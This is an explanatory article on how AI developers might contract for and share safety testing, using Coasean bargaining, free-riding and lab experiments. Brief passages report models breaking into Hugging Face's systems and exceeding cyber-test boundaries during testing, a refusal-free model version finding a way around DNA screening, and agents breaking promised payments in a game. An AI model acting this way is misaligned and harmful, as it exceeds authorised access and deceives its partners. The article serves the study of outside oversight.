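# Private contracts and markets for AI safety testing

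## What AI companies could contract for, and why they might

Developers of advanced AI models can agree by private contract to have their models tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or to share the cost and results of such tests, without a government ordering them to. The parties may be two developers, a developer and a testing organisation, or a larger group that includes insurers and big customers. Most agreements so far are between one developer and one tester, and their terms are confidential. Researchers have proposed wider schemes since at least 2023, when *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* called for a body of developers and outside testers to address badly allocated effort, a narrow range of evaluators and competition that lowers standards.

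A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A safety evaluation tests a model for capabilities or tendencies that could cause serious harm, or tests the safeguards and practices around the model. An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests the models or practices of a developer it does not belong to.

### What a safety evaluation involves

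SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the nonprofit, which tests what AI models can do in biology, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. The model scored higher than any human expert on each of four sets of hard questions about biology and laboratory work. SecureBio then gave it three groups of longer tasks to carry out with software tools, such as designing proteins and getting genetic sequences past the screening systems that DNA-synthesis companies use. Specialists in virology and molecular biology also questioned the model freely. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards. The model answered 99% of harmless prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

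When SecureBio ran the screening task, the version of the model that OpenAI intended to launch refused it. A second version, which lacked the trained refusals, found a known but impractical way around one commercial screening system on the large majority of attempts. A tester with only the launch version would have recorded a refusal and learned little about what a user could obtain by defeating the safeguards.

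Evaluations are meant to support different kinds of claims. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates tests of whether a model can do something, tests of whether its safeguards hold under attack, and comparisons between models. A capability test should draw out the best performance the evaluator can get, while a comparison has to keep the tasks, scoring and computing budget fixed, so a set-up designed for one often works badly for the other. Evaluators also test propensities, which are things a model tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving its users. Assessments of the company itself, such as its safety culture, were still almost unknown in January 2026.

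The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says outside evaluators can check a developer's own tests, try different methods on the same model, and supply expertise the developer lacks. A contract to check existing tests may require little more than documents and a repeat run, whereas a contract to try different methods requires the developer to let the evaluator choose them.

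The outside evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, some with a single speciality, together with a few companies, academic groups and government institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the whole dedicated workforce is only a few hundred full-time employees. It estimates that METR, a nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, had 21 to 50 staff, and that Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

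### What a test uses up

Expert time is the most obvious thing AI companies could contract for. In a virology test, for example, someone who understands the field has to write the questions, judge the answers and decide whether a high score means the model is dangerous or just has good general knowledge of biology.

Computing power has become a large cost because modern tests let a model work through long tasks with tools. The UK institute (UK AISI) describes capability as a curve that rises with the computing budget, so if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. OpenAI reports that in one of the institute's hacking tests, a tenfold increase in budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had still not levelled off. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets,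 gives some prices. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method). Doing each run eight times to measure the models' reliability would cost about $320,000.

Evaluators also need questions that are not in the model's training data, because a model trained on the questions or their answers may score well from memory. SecureBio therefore keeps one set of tasks private, compares scores on that set with scores on its other tasks, and forbids developers to train on any of its evaluations. New secret material can be expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws. He said these sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that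 he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

The remaining input is access to the unreleased model, and no market sells it. Only the developer can grant it.

### Three effects a deal might address

Shared testing could save money, reduce the harm that one developer's failure does to other developers, and reduce harm to the public. A deal that does one of these well may do nothing for the other two.

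Hugging Face illustrates the waste from duplicated testing with a frontier developer that pays to run a set of benchmarks, an academic group that pays again to reproduce part of the work, and an auditor and a journalist who each pay again. Most of them publish only a single score, so the next team cannot build on the detailed results. This evidence concerns public benchmarks, and the overlap between developers' confidential tests for dangerous abilities may be larger or smaller. Some repetition is also useful, since a second run can expose mistakes in the first. The sums are small compared with the $50 million to $100 million that the same article gives as the cost of training a frontier model. A frontier developer is unlikely to enter a complicated agreement to save a few hundred thousand dollars on computing. It has a better reason to share specialists and secret test questions, which are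 hard to replace quickly at any price.

The kind of good that the parties share affects who will pay for it. A party can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Detailed test results in an open repository are a public good because any developer can read them, regardless of who paid for the test runs. Many users can also share a club good at once, but its owners can exclude non-members. A bank of secret questions that an evaluator runs only for paying developers is a club good, and it has to stay one because publishing the questions would ruin it. Each new member adds some risk of a leak.

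Public goods invite free riding, where some enjoy a shared benefit and leave others to pay for it. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments. A company that paid nothing could still read the published findings and benefit from any rise in public trust.

Harm to other developers is an externality, an uncompensated effect on someone who did not choose the action that caused it. For example, during OpenAI's safety testing in July 2026, its models broke into Hugging Face's systems without human direction, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also found models acting beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests. Testing can thus create the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent, so developers have reason to want promises from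 one another about how securely they test as well as how much.

One company's failure can also hurt others by eroding trust. Brundage and colleagues point to commercial aviation, where manufacturers and airlines have long shared an interest in safety because far fewer people would fly if it were dangerous. Yet that interest did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after the US regulator had let Boeing certify most of the aircraft's parts itself. An AI developer's accident could even benefit its rivals by sending them customers. A developer will pay to make a rival safer only if it expects to lose more from the rival's failure than it gains.

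Most of the worst outcomes would fall on people outside the industry, such as the victims of a pathogen made with a model's help. These people are too many and too scattered to negotiate, and most do not know they are at risk. Developers bargaining among themselves will count this harm only to the extent that lawsuits, customers or the threat of regulation make it costly to them. They might even settle on a cheap common test that misses a danger several different tests would have caught. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies submit to scrutiny, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public stays exposed to the least responsible.

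All such deals have transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, agreeing on terms, checking performance and enforcing the agreement. Evaluators and developers now negotiate almost every evaluation separately, including its scope, the evaluator's access and the evaluator's right to publish. If five developers each hired the same five evaluators this way, they would have to negotiate 25 contracts. A standard contract would save much of that work, though the parties would still have to check that everyone complied.

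### Contracts, pledges, industry rules and laws

Developers have made many promises about outside testing, with different consequences for breaking them. A voluntary pledge is a public statement of intent. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document, unveiled by President Trump, pledging, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* described these steps as voluntary and as a sign that government regulation was not coming for now. A company that abandons such a pledge may be embarrassed, but a tester it never hired has no claim against it.

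A binding contract gives named parties duties that they can enforce against each other in court or before an arbitrator. It is usually narrower than a pledge, because each side must be able to say what it has agreed to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Under one of them, Apollo Research is to send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge. Even so, Apollo now has written terms it can cite, which the pledge did not provide.

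An industry body's rule binds those who adopt it, and those who break it usually risk losing membership or reputation. Several evaluators founded an association called the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent testing and covers conflicts of interest. SecureBio follows the standard and discloses where an evaluation fell short. The standard does not bind a developer that has not agreed to it.

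A law applies whether or not the developer consents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a third party independently audit their compliance with its rules every year. NPR's statement that no law mandates outside evaluations therefore needs some qualification, although auditing a developer's compliance is different from testing a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between a pledge and a law. Developers choose whether to sign it, but those that do must undergo outside evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

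### How much testing there is now

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, reporting on its abilities, risks and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation in 75 of these cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some received funding from a developer they helped to evaluate. Money for outside testing came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

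The count depends on what companies and evaluators disclose. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testers without naming them. The count also gives a quick run of a public benchmark the same weight as weeks of expert probing, so the 68% figure measures what appears in system cards and is only a rough guide to how effort is divided. Even so, the repeated use of the same evaluators matters for private deals, because developers that hire the same specialist already share that specialist's skills and private questions to some degree, without any agreement among themselves.

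That small group is short of time, model access and computing power. In July 2026, evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time before a release, sometimes days instead of the weeks they once had. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, and they reached its usage cap before they could finish a large test. The tests were also using more and more computing power. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. For SecureBio's work on the Astra model, OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio cut back its plans to fit but received four, according to NPR. Some developers also replace or update a model during the test without telling the evaluators, which can make the earlier results worthless.

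Timing is also a problem, because until recently outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it supplies external testing, but the breach did occur before the model's release.

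More money would ease some of these shortages. It can buy computing power immediately and trained evaluators after a delay. Time and access depend on the developer, who must accept a later launch or a greater risk of leaked secrets to provide them. At present developers grant both as a favour. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. A contract could oblige the developer to provide a fixed number of days, a reserved share of computing power and notice of any change to the model, but the developer would have to be willing to sign it.

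According to the Coase theorem in economics, parties who can bargain without cost will deal with an externality by themselves. But agreements about AI testing are costly to make, and the public is not a party to them. Which of the three effects (duplicated costs, harm to other developers, and harm to the public) can private agreements deal with, and under what conditions?

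## Working out whether there is a bargain to strike

Two parties have a bargain to strike when one can do something worth more to the other than it costs to do. Whether rival developers have such a bargain over a safety test depends on how much the test would save each of them and whether they can agree on a price. The theory of these bargains begins with the economist Ronald Coase.

### Coase's argument

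Economists in the 1950s generally thought that a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours should pay damages, pay a tax or move away. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) replied that protecting the neighbours also harms the factory. He asked which harm was more serious, and whether the parties could find the cheaper solution themselves.

His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the third steer. The cattle-raiser gives up that money if he keeps the steer, so he will again keep it only if it earns him more than $3. The rule changes who pays whom but not the size of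 the herd. A fourth steer would bring the damage to $10, and since a fence costs $9, the parties would do better to build one.

Later economists named this result the Coase theorem. It requires bargaining to cost almost nothing and the law to define who may do what, so that the parties know what they are trading. There must also be a payment that leaves both sides better off. If the third steer earns $2, any payment between $2 and $3 works. If it earns $4, no payment works, and the steer should stay because it is worth more than the crops it destroys.

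Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. When transaction costs exceed the gain from a deal, the parties do not make the deal, and the outcome depends on the rights the law gave them at the start. A single firm can sometimes avoid the problem by buying all the activities involved and letting its managers settle the conflict. Coase thought this likely where a contract would have to specify something hard to describe, such as a permitted amount of smell or noise.

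Coase thought that when smoke affects a vast number of people, handling the problem by contract or within a single firm might cost too much, and government regulation was particularly likely to help. He added that regulation is also costly, that officials are fallible and under political pressure, and that doing nothing is sometimes best.

### Two developers and a $10 million test

Suppose that developer A can run a test for $10m and that, if A fixes what the test finds, the chance of a serious incident falls from 2% to 1%. An incident would cost A $400m, its rival B $300m and the public $2,000m. B's figure is net of any gain from customers it would win from A. Testing and fixing would save each party, in expectation, 1% of what an incident would cost it.

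| | Loss from an incident | Expected saving | Expected saving if B's loss is $700m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $400m | $4m | $4m |
| Developer B | $300m | $3m | $7m |
| A and B together | $700m | $7m | $11m |
| The public | $2,000m | $20m | $20m |
| Everyone | $2,700m | $27m | $31m |

The test costs $10m and saves an expected $27m, so it is well worth running. But A would spend $10m to save $4m, so it needs at least $6m from someone else, and B will pay at most $3m. Even if they bargained honestly and at no cost, they would be $3m short. A merger would not help, because the combined company would save only $7m.

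Now suppose B would lose $700m, perhaps because customers would stop trusting every developer's models. B will pay up to $7m, and A will accept anything above $6m. At a price of $6.5m, each company comes out $0.5m ahead, so the test happens. The public gains $20m without paying anything.

The party missing from the first case is therefore the public, whose $20m gain would cover the $3m gap several times over. That gain might be spread over 100 million people, at 20 cents each, less than it would cost to contact them. Each person could also free ride by letting others pay. A government could pay on their behalf or require the test.

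Even if A and B strike a deal, they may buy too little testing. Suppose a further $10m of testing would cut the risk from 1% to 0.6%. With B's loss at $700m, this would reduce expected losses by $12.4m for everyone combined, but by only $4.4m for A and B, so they would not buy it.

B also has to believe that A would not run the test anyway. Coase noticed the same difficulty with the farmer, who will pay only to avoid damage that he expects to happen. He also noticed that the cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment, but thought this manoeuvre would not affect the final outcome. Such manoeuvres could matter more for AI, because if A threatens to skip a test that it had planned to run, and B waits to see whether A is bluffing, A may release the model before they agree.

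### What the parties know, owe and can pay

The example assumes that A and B know each other's figures, which rivals would normally keep secret. Suppose B's loss is either $700m or $1,200m. B knows which, but A thinks the two are equally likely. If A asks for just under $7m, B accepts in both cases and A gains almost $1m. If A asks for just under $12m, B accepts only if its loss is $1,200m, but A gains almost $3m on average. So A does better asking for the higher price, but then half the time the companies fail to agree on a test that would have benefited both.

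Letting B make the offer solves this problem, since B will offer slightly more than $6m and A will accept. But A may also have private information, such as the true cost of the test, which it can exaggerate. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyer and seller each privately know their own value, and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining procedure will complete every worthwhile trade without money from outside. Joseph Farrell applied this result to Coase's argument in 1987, and argued that a poorly informed official can sometimes do better than the parties' own bargaining.

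The proof does not imply that most deals will fail. If everyone knew that B would save at least $7m and that A needed at most $6m, a fixed price of $6.5m would always work. Deals are at risk when the gain is small or doubtful. The proof also makes an exception for deals with outside money, and foundations and governments, which already pay for some AI testing, could add to what a rival offers.

The next difficulty is that A and B may not know what A owes B if A releases an untested model and something goes wrong. If B's loss would be $700m, the test would go ahead under either of two clear rules. If A had to compensate B, the test would save A $11m and A would pay for it alone. If A owed nothing, B would pay A between $6m and $7m to run the test.

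The companies can still make a deal when they are uncertain about the rule. If both thought B had a 50% chance of winning in court, A would expect the test to save it $7.5m and B would expect to save $3.5m. The total is still $11m, more than the test's $10m cost. The deal fails when each side is confident of winning. Suppose B thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while A thinks B has a 10% chance. B then expects to recover most of its loss in court, so the test is worth only $2.1m to B. A expects to pay little, so the test is worth only $4.7m to A. Together they would spend at most $6.8m on the test. Coase therefore asked for well-defined rights and predictable legal results.

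Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, tested the first of these conditions in the laboratory and found that property rights had only a limited effect on whether people reached the efficient outcome. Disagreement about what a court would do may therefore be a greater obstacle than the lack of a rule.

Finally, the losses may be larger than a company can pay. If the law made A liable for everyone's losses in the original example, the test would save A the full $27m, and A would run it without any bargain. But if A could pay only $500m in claims before going bankrupt, the test would save it $4m of its own losses and $5m of claims. That $9m is less than the test's $10m cost, so A would skip it. The largest developers could pay far more than $500m, but the worst incidents could also cost far more than $2,000m. Insurance increases the money available for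 claims, but only up to the policy's limit. B should be equally wary of accepting A's promise of compensation in place of a test, because after a disaster many others would be claiming the same money.

### How people bargain in the laboratory

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, scholars of law and economics, began testing Coase's prediction in 1982, in experiments that McAdams (1998) reviews. Two students sat together with a chart showing what each would earn under seven options. A coin flip made one of them the controller, who could choose any option without the other's consent. Acting alone, the first student would choose the option that paid him $11 and her nothing, while the second would choose the one that paid her $12 and him nothing. Another option paid him $4 and her $10, the largest total on the chart. The other student could offer the controller part of the winnings to choose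 that option, and the experimenters would pay out whatever the two had written on an agreement form.

Of 24 pairs of students, 23 chose the option with the largest total payoff. When students could see only their own payoffs but could tell each other what they were, 19 of 20 pairs still chose it. In 1986 Hoffman and Spitzer tried groups of up to 20 people, which chose the largest total in 93% of 445 decisions. Groups of ten or twenty did so in 98% of theirs. Hoffman and Spitzer's first experiment lacked a comparison group that was unable to bargain, but Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee added one in a very similar game in 1985. Their students reached the largest total in none of 12 decisions without side payments, and in 15 of 17 when they could pay each other.

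The results were much weaker when three students each saw only their own payoffs and two of them shared control, with the lower of their two chosen numbers deciding the outcome. Only 9 of 15 groups found the best total. This arrangement is the closest to the position of rival developers, who hide their figures and can each spoil the result for the others, but 15 groups are too few for a reliable success rate.

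Many controllers also accepted less than the $11 or $12 they could have taken by themselves. An equal split of the $14 total gave each student $7. *Behind the Screens* (Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether sitting face to face explained this generosity. Some pairs bargained in person and others by online chat, with full information and ten decisions each. Efficient decisions were 22.5 percentage points less common by chat. Controllers there were also more than four times as self-regarding, and often turned down proposals that would have raised the total. Both groups improved with practice. In the later rounds, nearly all the face-to-face bargains were efficient, but the figure for chat levelled off at about 80%.

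Company negotiators may meet in person, but they answer to shareholders who would not want them to give up money out of politeness. The experiments also removed most transaction costs. The payoffs were certain and printed on a chart, and the experimenters enforced every agreement for free. Nobody had to estimate the chance of an accident or check whether a partner had done careful work. Most importantly, everyone affected by a decision was in the room, so even the larger groups' 98% success rate is weak evidence of whether a bargain between developers would protect the public.

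### Contracts between AI agents

Some economists have speculated that AI agents will make it very cheap to negotiate and tailor agreements. Peyman Shahidi and colleagues raised the prospect of a "Coasean Singularity" in 2025. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) took up the idea in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* and tested whether AI agents could write contracts that helped them to cooperate.

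Two copies of the same language model played on a four-by-four board of coloured squares. A player used up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player held red chips and the other blue, so on many boards at least one of them needed help. Reaching the goal was worth 20 points and each leftover chip 5 points. The players could promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but they could break that promise. Six models from 2025 played on 80 boards.

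Without contracts, the players together earned 77% of the highest possible score. On average they failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised, either on purpose or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small open model.

In another version, the players negotiated a contract before the first move. An AI judge turned their agreement into code listing the squares each player would pay for, and the game made the payments automatically. A player that could not pay scored zero. These coded contracts raised the joint score to 89% of the maximum.

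Contracts in plain language did worse. With these, a judge model reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with plain-language ones. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to complete the route. But agents with plain-language contracts then made fewer trades, and often cited the contract as their reason for refusing one.

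On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A company in the stronger position would have little reason to sign such a contract unless the other side paid it to.

This experiment supports the claim that enforceable promises help AI agents cooperate. It offers much less support for the claim that AI will make bargaining cheap, because Wyse and colleagues did not measure what the negotiations cost or compare them with human ones. Their computer also had access to every move and could enforce the coded contracts for free. To enforce an agreement about AI testing, someone would have to establish whether an evaluator had looked hard enough for dangerous behaviour, and that is much harder to observe than a move on a board.

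The six models are well behind today's best, so the results probably understate how well current agents negotiate. But better negotiators would not solve the problem that the public is missing from the bargain. Even if each of the 100 million people in the earlier example could be represented by an agent for less than 20 cents, each would do best by letting the others pay.

### How much testing a developer chooses alone

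A developer will do some testing for its own benefit even if nobody pays it to. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare how much testing a developer would choose with how much would be best for society. In the model, a single developer can sell an algorithm to N households over two periods, and it tests the algorithm through a limited release. In the first period it sells to some number of households and may learn how harmful the algorithm is. In the second it either releases the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it.

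Let v be the price a user will pay, after allowing for any harm she expects to suffer herself. Let h be the harm that one person's use is expected to do to each household and to the developer. Leaving aside what it might learn, the developer gains from another user whenever v is greater than h. Society gains only when v is greater than (N + 1)h, because the harm falls on all N households and the developer. Suppose there are a million households, v is $50 and h is a hundredth of a cent. One more user then does about $100 of harm in total, but the developer still gains from the sale because it receives $50 and bears only a hundredth of a cent of the harm.

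When h is below v/(N + 1), the developer and society both prefer an immediate full release. When h is between v/(N + 1) and v, the developer still releases to everyone at once, while society would be better off with a limited test. When h is above v, the developer also chooses a limited test, but generally one that exposes too many people.

The size of the test depends on how quickly a larger sample yields an answer. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test on m people succeeds with probability (m/k)^a, where k is the number of people that guarantees an answer and a is between 0 and 1. The best sample is then

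m = k × (aΛN/k)^(1/(1 − a)),

up to a maximum of k. Here Λ is the expected benefit of the information divided by the expected net cost of exposing one more person. A developer that ignores harm to others overestimates the benefit of a later release and underestimates the cost of exposure. Its Λ is therefore too high and its sample too large.

This differs from the $10m test, which exposed nobody and which A and B bought too little of. In both cases the developer neglects harm to other people, but a contract that simply required more testing could make matters worse if the developer tested by releasing early.

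One remedy is to charge the developer for the harm after it happens, as full legal liability would. In the model, this works perfectly if the developer and society agree about the risks. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects a smaller bill and releases too much. The charge also fails if the developer can lose no more than its sales revenue, because the developer then ignores any damage beyond that amount.

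The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. To get the right result, it would have to charge optimistic developers more, which would give every developer a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A single tax rate could still stop a harmful release in the second period by taking all the revenue, but it could not get developers with different beliefs to run tests of the right size in the first period.

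Different beliefs about the test would also obstruct the bargain between A and B. If A thought the test would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would expect to save $0.4m and would ask B for at least $9.6m, but B would pay no more than $7m, even with the larger loss.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend direct limits on release. The regulator first either approves the algorithm or restricts it to a test of a stated size, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society, even when developers have limited liability. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, but it needs good estimates of the benefits, the harms and how informative the test will be. The outcome is best according to society's beliefs, which could be wrong.

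The model also assumes that the developer can reverse the first release. This is reasonable for an AI model that runs on the developer's servers, but a developer cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Because the economic model has only one developer, it cannot show whether rivals' payments would improve that developer's choices.

The recommendation has changed as the research developed. In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles concluded that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough to reach the best outcome, though compulsory testing combined with liability came close when testing was cheap. In the September 2024 revision of their working paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) favoured testing followed by approval, but warned that it could not guarantee the best outcome because developers might choose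 the wrong level of innovation. The 2025 model removes that choice by starting with an algorithm that already exists, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach the same conclusion in their May 2026 version. Their strongest result therefore covers how to test and release a given model, but not whether the developer should have built it.

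## Deciding which companies must take part

In the bargain between A and B, either company could stop the deal by refusing. A deal among more companies can often go ahead without one of them, so each has a reason to stay out and let the others pay. The number of developers a deal needs depends on its purpose. A shared set of tests needs only enough members to cover its cost, but a promise to limit a shared danger becomes less valuable with each capable developer that stays out.

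### Five developers and a $30m test suite

Suppose that a shared suite of safety tests costs $30m and is worth $8m to each of five developers, all of whom can use it whether or not they help to pay for it. Four developers would gain $32m between them, so they can fund it, but three would gain only $24m and cannot. Any group large enough to build the suite does so and splits the cost equally.

If all five join, each pays $6m and comes out $2m ahead. But a developer that expects the other four to join would rather stay out. The four would still build the suite, at $7.5m each, and the fifth would get its $8m benefit without paying.

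| Other developers that join | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Four | $2m | $8m |
| Three | $0.5m | $0 |
| Two or fewer | $0 | $0 |

The Coase theorem, as usually stated, assumes that everyone is already taking part in the bargaining. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) objected that in a voluntary deal each party first decides whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. Even if bargaining has no transaction costs and always finds the best result for the participants, too few parties may take part. In their public-goods example, the possible outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

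The five developers could also end up at either extreme. If exactly four join, no member wants to leave, because the remaining three could not pay for the suite. The fifth developer does not want to join. The suite exists and nothing is wasted. But the outsider gains $8m and each member only $0.5m, so every developer wants to be the outsider.

If nothing settles which developer that will be, each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose each joins with the same probability p. A developer's choice matters in only two cases. With probability 4p³(1 − p), exactly three of the other four join, and joining earns it $0.5m. With probability p⁴, all four join, and joining costs it $6m, because it gains $2m instead of $8m. It is willing to leave the matter to chance only if these balance:

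0.5 × 4p³(1 − p) = 6p⁴

Dividing by 2p³ gives 1 − p = 3p, so p = 1/4. The group builds the suite if four or five developers join, which has probability

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 15/1024 + 1/1024 = 1/64.

Each developer's expected gain is $8m × (1/4)⁴, or $31,250, compared with the $2m it would get if all five shared the cost.

This problem would not arise with only four developers. Joining could not leave a developer worse off and would earn it $0.5m if the others joined too, so all four have good reason to join. Adding a fifth developer raises the suite's total value by $8m but cuts the chance of building it to 1 in 64. By the same calculation, adding a sixth cuts it to about 1 in 222.

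Dixit and Olson added that very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome. In this example, once attending the talks costs each developer more than about $3,300, no probability of joining above zero satisfies the balance, and the only outcome in which all five behave alike is that nobody comes. A group of exactly four would still hold together at that cost, but the five developers would have to settle which one stays out.

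These odds are probably too pessimistic for a handful of companies that know one another. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports a laboratory test of Dixit and Olson's game. The results were not fully efficient, but they were more efficient than the theory predicted, particularly with more players. Letting the players talk beforehand did little to help them form the right group. The theory also assumes that a party can refuse to hear offers for as long as it likes. But a developer that skips one meeting can expect an invitation to the next, and the others may put off buying the suite until that developer attends.

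### When developers hide what the tests are worth to them

So far we have assumed that every developer knows what the suite is worth to the others. Suppose instead that each has a 10% chance of valuing it at only $4m, that the others can't tell whether it does, and that they will build the suite only if all five agree to pay $6m each. A developer that values the suite at $4m will refuse, so the chance that all five accept is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With one such developer in the group, the suite would still be worth $36m in total, more than its $30m cost, so many of these refusals block a worthwhile deal. With 20 developers and a suite costing $120m, the chance of agreement falls to 12%.

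Charging less to developers that place a low value on the suite would let a developer that values it at $8m claim the lower value too. The larger the group, the less likely that claim is to decide whether the project goes ahead, so the developer has less reason to be truthful. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when everyone must agree and each party's value is private and independent of the others', the chance of approving a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the number of parties grows. They also gave an example in which the chance falls to zero even though everyone knows that the project is worthwhile.

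The result also requires that contributions be voluntary, that they cover the cost without outside money, and that nobody can be shut out of the benefit (Dearden 1997, *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*). A deal may succeed if any one of these conditions doesn't hold. The values developers place on testing are also unlikely to be independent, since one alarming incident could make testing more valuable to all of them. Linked values can sometimes make the efficient outcome possible (Norman 2002, *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*). The theorem therefore gives more reason to doubt a scheme that needs hundreds of AI companies and their customers to agree than one with five members.

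### Getting the fifth developer to pay

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute that binds only if enough others make the same promise. Contributors therefore don't risk paying for something that never gets built. In the five-developer example, nobody pays unless the group can afford the suite, so the 1 in 64 figure already includes that protection. An assurance contract that takes effect at four signatures changes nothing, because the fifth developer can still stay out and benefit.

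Raising the threshold to five makes every signature essential. A developer that refuses now gives up a $2m gain instead of coming out $8m ahead, so each should sign. But the last one to sign could demand to pay nothing and to receive almost $2m as well, because the other four would pay up to $32m between them rather than lose the suite, which costs $30m.

The threshold may also not be credible. If one developer refuses for good, the other four can abandon the contract and build the suite anyway, gaining $0.5m each. An evaluator hired to build it would rather waive the threshold than lose the work. A developer that expects this will again prefer to stay out.

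A threshold of four is believable because three developers cannot pay for the suite on their own. The developers could name four signatories and, if the suite needs replacing every year, take turns sitting out. Over five years, each developer would gain $0.5m in each of the four years it pays and $8m in the year it sits out. That averages $2m a year, the same as if all five split the cost equally every year. The others would have to trust the developer that sat out first to pay in later years.

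Exclusion avoids the problem if the suite is a club good, open only to developers that pay. Staying out is then worth nothing, so all five join. Exclusion also helps when values are private. Norman found that in large groups a fixed fee does almost as well as the best voluntary scheme. The group announces a fee, goes ahead if enough parties accept it, and admits only those who pay. In the example with hidden values, the fee could be $7.5m, with any surplus returned. The suite would go ahead whenever at least four developers valued it at $8m, which raises the chance from 59% to 92%. However, the group would turn away any developer unwilling to pay the fee, even though that developer would have gained $4m from the tests at no cost to anyone.

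The threat to exclude is hard to keep up once the suite exists. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give the example of two families on an island who both want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But if one family refuses, the other will buy the poor cable and later sell it access for 10. The family that refused then gains 10, and its neighbour gains 5.

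Developers could use the same tactic with test suites. If late buyers could bargain the price of access down to $4m, a developer would gain $4m by waiting but only $2m by joining. Three founders might then pay $10m each, more than the suite is worth to any of them, and depend on selling access to the other two developers. The founders could announce a high price for latecomers, but once they had spent the $30m, they would be tempted to accept whatever a latecomer offered. A low price for latecomers could also lead the founders to build a smaller suite, like the family with the poor cable.

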